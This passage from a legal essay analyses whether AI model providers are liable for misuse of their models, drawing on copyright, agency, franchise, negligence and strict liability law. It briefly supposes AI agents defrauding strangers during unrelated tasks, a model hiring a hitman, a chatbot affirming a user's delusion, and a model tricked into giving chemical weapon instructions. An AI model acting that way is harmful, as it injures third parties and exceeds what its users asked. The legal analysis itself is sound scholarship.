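The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, some of whom sold to traffickers. Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or given reason to think the manufacturers tracked dealers "two levels down". A provider, a deployer and a fraudulent user form a similar chain.

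Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source, but it still used high-pressure sales methods and gave him special discounts on his largest orders. A provider that noticed a customer sending millions of bank letters and offered it a bulk discount would resemble the pharmacy.

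These decisions may not settle the victims' claim. In both, the Court was interpreting federal statutes. Claims for ordinary fraud usually arise under state law, and state courts can take a different view of aiding and abetting. Jackson, concurring in the gun case, left open whether the same conduct might be enough in other contexts. Kagan also made an exception for an independent duty to act, so the provider's inaction might weigh more heavily toward liability if negligence law gave it such a duty.

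### What each claim requires

Contributory liability remains broader in trademark law than in copyright law. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difference, and Ochoa expects trademark defendants to ask courts to eliminate it. A provider might therefore be liable for ignoring a complaint that its users are putting fake logos on products, even though it could safely ignore a similar complaint about copyrighted song lyrics.

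Patent law, which Thomas took as his model, is a little less strict about knowledge than his opinion might suggest. A company is liable for inducing patent infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Court accepted wilful blindness in place of knowledge. The Court held that recklessness and negligence were not enough.

| Claim | Required state of mind | Is it enough to keep serving a known wrongdoer? |
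|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright, in the appeals courts before *Cox* | Knowledge of the infringement, along with a material contribution to it | Often |
| Contributory copyright since *Cox* | Intent, shown by inducement or a service tailored to infringement | No |
| Contributory trademark | Intent to induce, or knowledge or reason to know that the customer infringes | Yes |
| Inducing patent infringement | Knowledge, or wilful blindness, that the acts infringe | No, there must be active encouragement |
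| Aiding and abetting, in *Taamneh*, and *Smith & Wesson* | Conscious and culpable participation, meant to help the wrong succeed | Rarely, without something more |
| Vicarious copyright | None | Knowledge is irrelevant; control and direct financial benefit decide |

### Whether *Cox* narrows vicarious liability too

The last row of the table may look out of place after *Cox*, because it suggests that a company that received no notices might be liable, when a company that received 163,148 and did little about them is not.

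On one reading, the Court left vicarious liability as it was. It declined the music companies' request to review the ruling on financial benefit, which does not decide whether that ruling was right. Thomas named vicarious liability as one of two recognised categories and said the case concerned the other. Lower courts still treat contributory and vicarious claims separately. In *Lee v. SBS*, a man without a lawyer sued eBay over karaoke machines that he said contained his music. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a federal court in California dismissed his contributory claim in July 2026 under the new test. The court then applied the old test to his vicarious claim and rejected it because the ability to remove listings did not by itself show that eBay could stop the sellers.

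The other reading starts from Thomas's remark that the Court is "loath to expand" secondary copyright liability beyond its precedents, since Congress ordinarily creates such liability expressly. The Copyright Act expressly provides for neither vicarious nor contributory liability. Both developed largely in the lower courts, and Thomas gave no weight to those courts' half-century of using the knowledge test. A judge who took the same approach to *Green* and its successors might confine them to shops, dance halls and similar premises. Ochoa accepts that *Cox* formally leaves vicarious liability untouched, but thinks an honest reading of the decision should make it "equally problematic" to hold access providers vicariously liable. He still expects copyright owners to rely on the doctrine.

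The better reading of the Court's decision is that it leaves the doctrine intact. The oddity is also less serious than it looks, because vicarious liability never depended on blame. But a cautious judge could cite the words "loath to expand" as a reason not to stretch the control test to a new kind of business, such as supplying AI models. A provider of hosted access could not rely on everything in the opinion, however. Thomas wrote that internet providers "cannot directly control how their Internet services are used", which is much less true of a company whose own servers produce each answer.

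### The writing tool before and after a complaint

Before anyone complains, the publisher of the song has a weak contributory claim against the provider. A general-purpose language model has many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. To show inducement, the publisher would need evidence from the provider's own words and conduct. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's advice to AI companies, lists product design, marketing and internal messages as the places to look. If the provider's sales staff had shown deployers how to get full song lyrics out of the model, the claim would be much stronger, even if the provider had never heard of this user. Ignorance of the particular misuse is no defence for a company that promoted that kind of misuse, and Grokster and StreamCast did not know which files people were copying either.

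The publisher could also base its claim on one feature instead of the whole model, as authors suing NVIDIA have done over scripts for downloading a dataset. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal argue in their suit against the image generator Midjourney that *Cox* still allows claims that a defendant intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

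Suppose the publisher writes to the provider, identifies the website with the lyrics, and asks it to stop the user from making more copies. Under the test in *Perfect 10*, the provider would have had to take simple measures or risk liability. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, it could do nothing and still win, provided it had not encouraged the copying. Sotomayor's test would depend on what the provider could work out from the letter. If the deployer sends every user's requests through one account, the provider may be unable to tell who made the copy, just as Cox could not tell who was copying through the smaller internet companies it served. If each request carries a user number and the same user keeps asking for the same publisher's songs, a court could more easily infer intent. If the model's weights are open, the provider cannot stop the user even after a complaint.

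Some judges may apply the majority's rule less strictly. Six days after *Cox*, a trial judge let the photographer Michael Grecco proceed with claims alleging that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished the case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowledge plus insufficient action cannot establish liability. Justin Hughes, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, doubts that arguments from wilful blindness will succeed either. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the decision will generally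 make suits against AI companies over users' infringements harder to win. Still, a provider would be safer answering the publisher's letter than ignoring it.

Under *Taamneh*, the provider is not liable for the fraudulent letters merely because it knows that some users are swindlers. If the bank had warned the provider and named the user, the victims would have the evidence of specific knowledge that Mexico lacked. Yet Kagan thought it "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers on ordinary terms could ever amount to aiding and abetting, so the victims would also want evidence that the provider gave the user special treatment. They could argue too that the social media companies "stood back and watched", whereas the provider's model composed the letters. The provider would answer that its model writes for everyone in the same automatic way, just as Twitter's algorithms recommended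 posts to everyone. That answer would be less convincing once the bank had named the user.

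## The view that a deployer is a customer, not an agent

The law on aiding and abetting offers little help to the people who lost money to the fraudulent bank letters. A vicarious claim looks more promising because it would not require the provider to have known about the fraud. If a court applied copyright's control test, the victims could argue that the provider can refuse any request and earns a fee on each one. Opponents of that test say the court should ask instead whether the deployer or the user was working for the provider. They see a deployer as a customer that buys access to a model, builds its own product and keeps the profits. A company, they argue, is not liable for its customers' wrongs merely because it could stop serving them.

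### Why fraud has a stricter test than copyright

Fraud, defamation and bodily injury fall mostly under state tort law, the law of civil wrongs, where a defendant is ordinarily liable only for its own fault. An employer's liability for its employees is an exception, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), and agency law limits that exception. Copyright judges dropped one of those limits, the requirement of control over the manner and means of the work.

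In tort, a test of control and profit would make many businesses liable. A shopping centre, for example, might take a percentage of its tenants' sales and have the power to evict any of them for misconduct. If a tenant's shop assistant hit a customer, a test like the one in *Green* would make the centre liable. Under ordinary tort law, the centre would be liable only if it had been careless itself or had the kind of control over the assistant that an employer has.

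Someone defrauded of their savings may reasonably ask why the law should protect songwriters better. Judges developed the broader copyright rule in cases about dance halls and record departments, but that history does little to justify the difference. A better justification is that copyright infringers are already liable without fault, so it is a fairly short step to hold the business that supervised the copying and profited from it strictly liable too. Fraud requires a deliberate lie, so it is a longer step to hold a company liable for a lie it did not tell. Employers are sometimes liable for their employees' frauds, however, so this is only a reason for caution about extending the copyright rule to fraud.

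### Who counts as an agent

Courts often begin with the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential but non-binding summary of judge-made law. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

An agent owes the principal loyalty. While the relationship lasts, the agent must follow lawful instructions about the work and must not compete with the principal or help its competitors. These duties result from agency rather than define it, but they are a useful check. If it would be absurd to expect one business to owe them to another, the two are probably not agent and principal.

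A principal is not automatically liable for every careless or dishonest act by an agent. The Restatement makes an employer vicariously liable for employees, and it counts an agent as an employee only if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, cites a federal appeals court that contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the "much more significant and intrusive" control that makes an agent an employee. Chang thinks the difference is smaller than it sounds, because a right to control counts even if the employer rarely uses it.

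The employee must also have been acting within the scope of employment. This covers work the employer assigned and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. For example, it covers a delivery driver who hits a pedestrian while making deliveries, but not one who burgles a house after work. It can also cover deliberate wrongs, and the California Supreme Court noted in *Patterson* that employers are sometimes liable even for employees' crimes.

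Independent contractors usually fall outside this rule. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* gives the example of an electrician who sets his own hours and fees, uses his own tools and does the job as he sees fit. Exceptions include duties that the law does not let anyone delegate. Calling someone an independent contractor in a contract does not make them one, because, as Chang explains, courts look at whether the elements of agency are present in fact.

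### Applying agency law to the letters

The victims' first difficulty is that the deployer does not act on the provider's behalf. The provider agrees to answer the deployer's requests, and in return the deployer only has to pay and obey the usage policy. The deployer sells the writing tool under its own name, sets the price and keeps what its users pay. If it were an agent, it would be disloyal whenever it sent requests to a rival's model, which a customer is free to do.

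A different contract could change this. If the provider paid the deployer a commission to sign up customers in the provider's name, the deployer might well be the provider's agent when making those sales. That alone would not make the deployer the provider's agent in everything else, much less make the deployer's customers the provider's agents.

Control over manner and means is also hard to prove. A principal can normally give new instructions as the work goes on. The provider can forbid the deployer to allow fraud, but an ordinary access contract would not entitle it to decide whom the deployer hires, how the deployer's tool looks or who may use it. The deployer may comply if the provider threatens to end the contract, but any important supplier has that sort of influence over its customers without becoming their principal.

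The user is even further from being the provider's agent than the deployer is. To connect the provider to the user through the deployer, the victims would have to show that the user was a subagent, which the Restatement defines as someone an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The user here is a swindler, a paying customer who writes to strangers to take their money. Even if a court treated the swindler as the provider's employee, the fraud would look like an independent course of conduct, since it served no purpose of the provider's. The provider earned a small fee for generating the letters, but the swindler did not send them for that purpose. If the deployer had sent the letters, the victims would have one fewer step to prove, but the deployer would still have been acting for itself.

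The victims might argue instead that the user or the deployer at least appeared to be the provider's agent. Schepler and Wolf mention a smaller group of franchise cases brought on this basis. Under the Restatement, apparent authority depends on a reasonable belief traceable to something the principal did. The victims believed that their bank had written to them, and the provider had done nothing to suggest that either the bank or the swindler spoke for the provider. The deployer's own customers might have a slightly stronger argument if the provider had let the deployer display a "powered by" badge, but most people would take the badge to identify the supplier of a component, not the owner of the business.

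### The comparison with franchises

Courts have long dealt with companies that write detailed rules for businesses they do not own. In the usual fast-food arrangement, a franchisee pays royalties and fees to trade under a franchisor's brand. The franchisor prescribes how to run the business and can end the contract if the franchisee breaks the rules. This is similar to Green's position with its record departments, so many franchisors would have both control and a financial benefit under copyright's test, yet they usually win in tort cases.

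Patterson worked at a Domino's store in California owned by a company called Sui Juris, and alleged that a supervisor, Miranda, had sexually harassed her. Domino's had an area leader who monitored 101 franchises, inspected stores, and coached owners and staff on food safety, hygiene and deliveries. She could also recommend that Domino's send a notice of default. According to the store's owner, the area leader had said Miranda should be fired. The trial judge thought this was an offhand remark that the owner had ignored, and ruled for Domino's. An appeals court thought a jury could find that Domino's had meddled in employment decisions.

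The California Supreme Court restored the ruling for Domino's by four votes to three. In the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, it held that a franchisor is liable on such claims only if it has kept or taken on "a general right of control" over matters such as the hiring, supervision, discipline and relevant day-to-day behaviour of the franchisee's staff. According to Perkins Coie's *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza, LLC*, the majority rejected the argument that a comprehensive operating system is enough by itself. The close vote suggests that a franchisor more involved in staffing could lose.

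The majority saw good reasons for franchisors' rules. The rules let a franchisor maintain quality in distant stores, and under trademark law the owner of a mark is expected to monitor how others use it. If every such rule exposed franchisors to claims over their franchisees' employees, they would have to choose between protecting their brands and avoiding liability.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen*, a jail inmate on work release named Pierce left his job at an Arby's restaurant in Madison without permission. He shot and seriously injured his former partner Robin Kerl, shot and killed David Jones, and then killed himself. Kerl and Jones's estate claimed that the restaurant's owner had supervised Pierce negligently and that Arby's, as franchisor, was vicariously liable. The court ruled for Arby's. According to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Franchisor not vicariously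 liable for negligence* (2004), the court held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the "specific aspect" of the franchisee's business that allegedly caused the harm. Ordinary standards of quality and operation do not normally give it that control.

A later case is closer to the problem of usage policies. A customer sued Burger King over a failure to deal with snow and ice at a franchised restaurant, relying entirely on the company's operations manual. The manual told franchisees to clear the snow, spread ice melt and put up warning signs. According to *Vicarious Liability*, an article from the law firm Wiley, the court applied the test from *Kerl* and found that Burger King did not have the necessary control. The manual covered this specific danger, but that did not give Burger King control over how the restaurant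 dealt with snow and ice from day to day.

Franchisors can be held liable, however. In *Nichols v. Arthur Murray* (1967), a customer had paid a franchised dance studio for lessons that never took place. The franchisor had the right to control the employment of everyone who worked there. It set minimum tuition fees, chose the institution that financed students, and could pay refunds and charge them to the studio. It also held a fund, built up from the studio's weekly payments, that it could use to settle claims. The court held the franchisor responsible for the studio's contracts with its students because it had left the studio no independence in running the business.

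A provider's usage policy is much more like Burger King's manual than Arthur Murray's contract. Banning fraud and reserving the right to close accounts should not make the deployer the provider's agent, whereas in copyright law the same powers are the publisher's main evidence of control. A cautious provider therefore need not fear that writing stricter rules will turn its customers into employees. The comparison with Arthur Murray would be fair if the provider chose the deployer's staff, set its prices and handled its refunds, but few businesses would buy access to a model on those terms.

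The victims' best reply uses the test from *Kerl*. The wording of the letters deceived them, and with hosted access the provider's servers produced that wording. They could argue that this was the specific aspect of the business that caused the harm, and that the provider controlled it more completely than any franchisor controls a kitchen. The argument has some force, but it proves only that the provider controlled its own model. The user still decided to pose as a bank and chose whom to cheat. If the victims complain that the model should have refused, they are accusing the provider of its own failing. With open weights, they could not make the control argument, because the provider's servers would not have produced the wording.

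### Control in English and Australian law

English courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee or in a relationship "akin to employment". In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required of job applicants and staff. The bank had arranged the appointments and supplied the report form, but the UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor was in business on his own account.

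In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the same court treated control as one of several features that can make a relationship akin to employment. Others include pay and how integral the work is to the organisation. The wrong must also be closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do. An elder of the congregation had raped a friend who was also a member. The court thought his role was akin to employment but the rape was not closely enough connected with it.

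The High Court of Australia took a stricter approach in *Bird v DP* (2024), holding that a Catholic diocese was not vicariously liable for a priest's abuse of a child, because the priest was not its employee. The court refused to adopt the English category of relationships akin to employment. A plaintiff in Australia therefore cannot make up for the lack of an employment relationship by proving extensive control. A deployer that runs its own business would probably fall outside the English rule as well, for the same reason as the doctor.

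### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

The most important American case on AI and agency concerns the reverse question, whether an AI vendor was the agent of its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal employment discrimination laws cover an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated applicant screening to it.

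In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used its software. She thought Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. It made no difference that software did the work instead of a person. She wrote that a spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its product to filter out all applicants over forty, and neither would the email provider that delivered the rejections, because neither product takes part in deciding whom to hire.

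Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that designs its tool, without the employers' knowledge, to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin observed that if the vendor was not liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be.

Knowledge mattered to only some of Mobley's claims. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts to show that Workday intended the outcome. She also dismissed a California claim that Workday had aided and abetted the employers, partly because Mobley had not alleged that Workday knew they were discriminating, but she allowed him to try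 again. Workday could therefore be liable without knowing that its tools were unfair, but only for what its own tools did.

A ruling of 22 June 2026 made that last point explicit for the California-law claims. Workday argued that its liability had to depend on its customers' liability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that Judge Lin disagreed, because California law makes such an agent directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. On this reasoning, *Mobley* is about a vendor's own conduct, although lawyers sometimes cite it as a case of vicarious liability for AI vendors.

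It is less clear how the usual requirement of control fits. Lin noted that there was no allegation that customers tightly controlled Workday's tools, and relied on the function that the customers had delegated. Chang argues that employers did have control, because they can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override particular decisions. Even if a provider has similar powers over a deployer, that does not make the deployer its agent, because control is only one element of agency. An employer that uses Workday has asked it to screen applicants on the employer's behalf, whereas a provider has not asked the deployer to act on the provider's behalf. Chang does not think the publisher of open weights becomes the agent of an employer that runs the model itself, since the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

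*Mobley* does little to help the victims of the letters. If the provider was anyone's agent, it was the deployer's or the user's, and an agent that unknowingly passes on its principal's lie has not committed fraud. The ruling matters more to companies whose models make decisions for their customers when those decisions fall under a statute that covers agents.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, so Chang says this could be the largest such collective ever certified. In March 2026, HR Dive reports, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants in this way. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately because an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's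 *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The parties were then still gathering evidence, and no court had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Treating the model itself as the agent

Some scholars would treat the AI system as the employee. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) develops the analogy with an employer's liability, and Mihailis Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025) proposes a standard for judging whether a system has been negligent. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the general idea as making a system's users and developers vicariously liable whenever it does something that would be a tort if a legal person did it. This would be new law, because under the Restatement an agent is a person who can consent and owe loyalty, and a model is not a legal person.

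The proposal bases liability on the provider's relationship with its model, so it does not matter that deployers work for themselves. But the victims would then have to show that the model itself did wrong. Suppose the swindler told it that the bank had commissioned the letters. The model would no more be a fraudster than a human secretary who reasonably believed that story, so the provider would have no wrong to answer for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by convincing the model that they are needed to defend against one. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, even if the provider should have had monitoring that detected what the user was doing.

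His next objection concerns the scope of employment. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy party supplies, and along the way the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. An employer is not ordinarily liable for an act so remote from the job, so courts would have to extend the scope of employment well beyond its present limits to hold the provider liable.

The same difficulty is greater with open weights. Ramakrishnan argues that once someone downloads and runs a model, it no longer acts on its developer's behalf. He compares the model to a young person who gets job training from a charity and later commits a tort while working for someone else, and in that case the charity is not vicariously liable. Yet he thinks a developer who released a model without taking any care to prevent dangerous outputs should sometimes be liable, and vicarious liability would not cover that case.

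Ramakrishnan's most technical objection is that it can be hard to say what makes a model "negligent". If a model hires a hitman, its wrongdoing is clear, but it is harder to identify what it did wrong if it gives a mistaken diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine. A court could compare the model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors come to rely on that same model, its errors become the standard, and by definition the model can never fall below that standard.

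For a general-purpose model, there may be no sensible comparison. Ramakrishnan imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. No human profession covers everything such an assistant does. If it is compared with other AI systems, it is unclear whether they should have the same architecture, use the same amount of computing power or do the same tasks. If a deployer has added software around the model, it is also unclear why the combined system should set the standard for the provider. These are strong objections to vicarious liability for a model's carelessness, but they hardly affect liability for conduct that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it.

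That is also where Ramakrishnan concedes that the proposal has an advantage. Negligence law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses unless they had a special relationship with the defendant. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that relied on a carelessly prepared audit report could not recover its loss from the accountants. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent, without being told to, cheats a stranger. Under the usual rule, the stranger would have no negligence claim, however carelessly the provider had tested the agent. The stranger would have a remedy if the provider were liable for the agent's fraud as an employer is for an employee's.

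If a shop's security system wrongly suspects someone of theft and locks them in, vicarious liability could similarly help that person, because most courts do not recognise a claim for negligent imprisonment. Ramakrishnan would rather fill these gaps by extending negligence, partly because a testing company or data supplier may be badly at fault without plausibly being the model's principal.

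## The view that a provider should answer for its own carelessness

Supporters of this view would base liability on the provider's own conduct, whatever its relationship with the deployer. They think a provider should pay for harm that follows from its failure to take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen, but not for someone else's crime if it was careful. This is the law of negligence, which Ramakrishnan describes as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

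A plaintiff in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the provider knew of the particular misuse. If the provider should have foreseen that fraudsters would use its model to pose as banks, it does not matter that nobody there knew of the particular fraudster. Knowledge is still relevant, because a provider that has seen warning signs must do more than one that has not. Unlike a vicarious claim, a negligence claim fails if the provider took reasonable care.

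The song's publisher would gain little by suing the provider for carelessness, because federal copyright law generally displaces state-law claims that are really about copying. The victims of the fraudulent bank letters and people whom a user physically injures have more reason to try such a claim.

### When one person has to control another

Under section 315 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), people generally have no duty to control a third person's conduct to prevent physical harm. Someone who overhears two strangers planning a robbery, for example, has no duty to stop them. The "duty to control" is an exception that applies only to someone who has a special relationship with the third person or the potential victim.

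Sections 316 to 319 set out special relationships with the person who causes the harm. Parents must take reasonable care to control their young children. Employers must take similar care to control off-duty employees who are on the employer's premises or using its equipment. A prison or secure hospital must take care to control people in its charge who it knows, or should know, are dangerous.

Section 318 comes closest to hosted access. It applies to someone who lets another person use their land or belongings and is present at the time, such as a car owner riding as a passenger. The owner must take reasonable care to control the user if the owner knows they can do so and knows or should know that it is necessary. The victims of the letters could argue that the provider's servers are its belongings and that its software is "present" for every request. That argument stretches a rule about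 people who can see what is going on, and the victims would still need to show that some sign should have alerted the provider to this user.

The Institute's later *Restatement (Third)*, in its volumes on physical and emotional harm, keeps the general rule for defendants whose own conduct did not create the risk (section 37). Section 41 lists relationships that create a duty to protect outsiders, including parents with children, custodians with people in custody, employers with employees whose jobs help them do harm, and mental health professionals with patients. The list does not include suppliers and their customers, but courts may add to it.

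The rule for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. People suing AI companies over violence by users want courts to treat chatbot companies similarly.

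### Releasing a model that people will misuse

A provider with no duty to restrain its users may still be careless about what it releases. Section 37 does not protect a defendant whose own conduct created the risk, and under section 19 of the same Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. If a provider releases a model knowing that it writes convincing letters in any bank's name, the release is the provider's own conduct. The victims of a swindler who uses the model can complain about the release without arguing that the provider should have been watching the swindler.

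Negligent entrustment is an older application of this idea. Someone who supplies a car, a gun or another object is liable for physical harm if they knew or had reason to know that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. "Reason to know" is narrower than "should have known". The supplier must already have information that would lead a reasonable person to infer the danger, and does not have to go looking for it. A provider that has never heard of the swindler is therefore safe from this claim, but it would be more exposed if it had closed his account for fraud a month earlier and then let him open another with the same payment card.

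Courts also limit liability for ordinary commerce. The commentary to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to find out whether their customers hold valid driving licences. It is foreseeable that some buyers will drive badly, but the commentary calls it "troublesome" to send such claims to juries without a judge first considering public policy. A provider would compare itself to the car dealer, though the comparison suits open weights better than hosted access, because the dealer's part ends with the sale. But a company that cannot correct its mistakes after releasing the weights may have to be more careful beforehand.

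### Ramakrishnan's argument from benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's case for negligence liability starts from examples in which liability without fault seems wrong. One model teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack and empties a crypto wallet. Another makes sending emails so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to far more computers. He thinks virtually all courts would refuse to hold the developer liable merely because its model made these crimes possible. In a third example, a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable to a misdiagnosed patient, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to distrust the university.

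His general argument concerns externalised benefits, which are gains that go to people other than the business that produces them. Suppose a user asks which doses of a common medicine are safe. The provider earns a small fee for the answer, while the user may avoid an overdose. If the provider had to pay whenever someone used such an answer for self-harm, it would have good reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

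Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter for letters in banks' names would prevent $300,000 of fraud a year. It would cost $100,000 to run and would block genuine letters worth $250,000 to their senders and recipients. The total burden of $350,000 exceeds the expected loss, so omitting the filter is not careless. But if the provider earns only $25,000 in fees from the genuine letters, it would install the filter under strict liability, because the filter would cost it $125,000 and save it $300,000 in damages.

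These figures are invented, and a court would seldom have such good ones. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges and juries will make mistakes, and that the cost of lawsuits may make developers too cautious even under negligence. He thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, for instance by ruling that there was no duty. He says some people in the industry think developers should never be liable for misuse, and he rejects that view, but he leaves open how far their liability should go. His argument is therefore more useful for choosing between negligence and strict liability than for predicting which victims would win.

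### Weil's argument for strict liability

People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. Courts call such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can expose others to large risks even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating frontier AI similarly. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its model still causes a disaster, the victims get nothing under negligence law.

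*Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”*, a summary of Weil's proposal, criticizes current law for requiring plaintiffs to prove negligence and for greatly limiting punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter rather than to compensate. It also suggests that legislatures require developers of advanced systems to carry liability insurance. Like vicarious liability, Weil's rule would apply to a provider that was neither careless nor aware of the misuse. But it would depend on the danger of the provider's own activity, so plaintiffs would not have to prove that the provider controlled anyone.

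Weil responds to the argument about benefits in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) by arguing that if AI development does good that developers are not paid for, governments should subsidise it with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether its model should give a particular answer. A developer with a large grant would still lose money by letting its model write code that one user in a thousand might turn into a weapon. To change that decision, a subsidy would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, and he doubts that any government will create such a subsidy soon or could run it well.

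Existing doctrine also poses difficulties for Weil. Courts have generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In the words of the Restatement's commentary, "it is not the sale of guns itself that is dangerous". The *Restatement (Third)* also excludes activities in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread quickly among developers. A legislature could ignore both limits, but it would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously presumably counts. It is harder to say whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, also counts. Ramakrishnan thinks lawmakers could draw the line only by weighing danger against justification, which negligence law already does.

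Weil's case is strongest for rare catastrophes that careful developers might still cause. It hardly applies to the bank letters. Ramakrishnan thinks sending emails efficiently is not an abnormally dangerous capability, and surely neither is writing a plausible letter.

The two positions are closer on proof than they first appear. Suppose a chatbot confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer from the model's behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. Courts already allow this kind of inference in some accident cases, under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Ramakrishnan's approach would spare plaintiffs much of the burden that Weil complains of, but the developer could still try to prove that it had been careful.

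### Defective models and defective parts

Product liability overlaps with negligence. A company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. The defect may lie in how one item was made, in the design, or in missing warnings. Ramakrishnan thinks a model's misbehaviour usually resembles a design defect, because every copy shares the flaw. He also writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and that only ordinary negligence would apply to a service. He points out that even if models are products, product liability would not cover many releases of open weights, because it generally applies only to commercial sale or distribution.

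A provider that sells to deployers resembles the maker of a part. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective part liable when another company's finished product was dangerous. One reason was that the maker could not insure against every product that might include its part. A provider could make the same argument if its model worked properly and the deployer had removed the safeguards.

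In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered similar claims against an upstream company. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III spent months talking to chatbots on the Character A.I. app, became dependent on it and died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, the founders developed the underlying model while working at Google. Google employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to its output, and Google refused to release it. The founders left and launched the app through their own company, and Google supplied that company with computing power. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired the founders.

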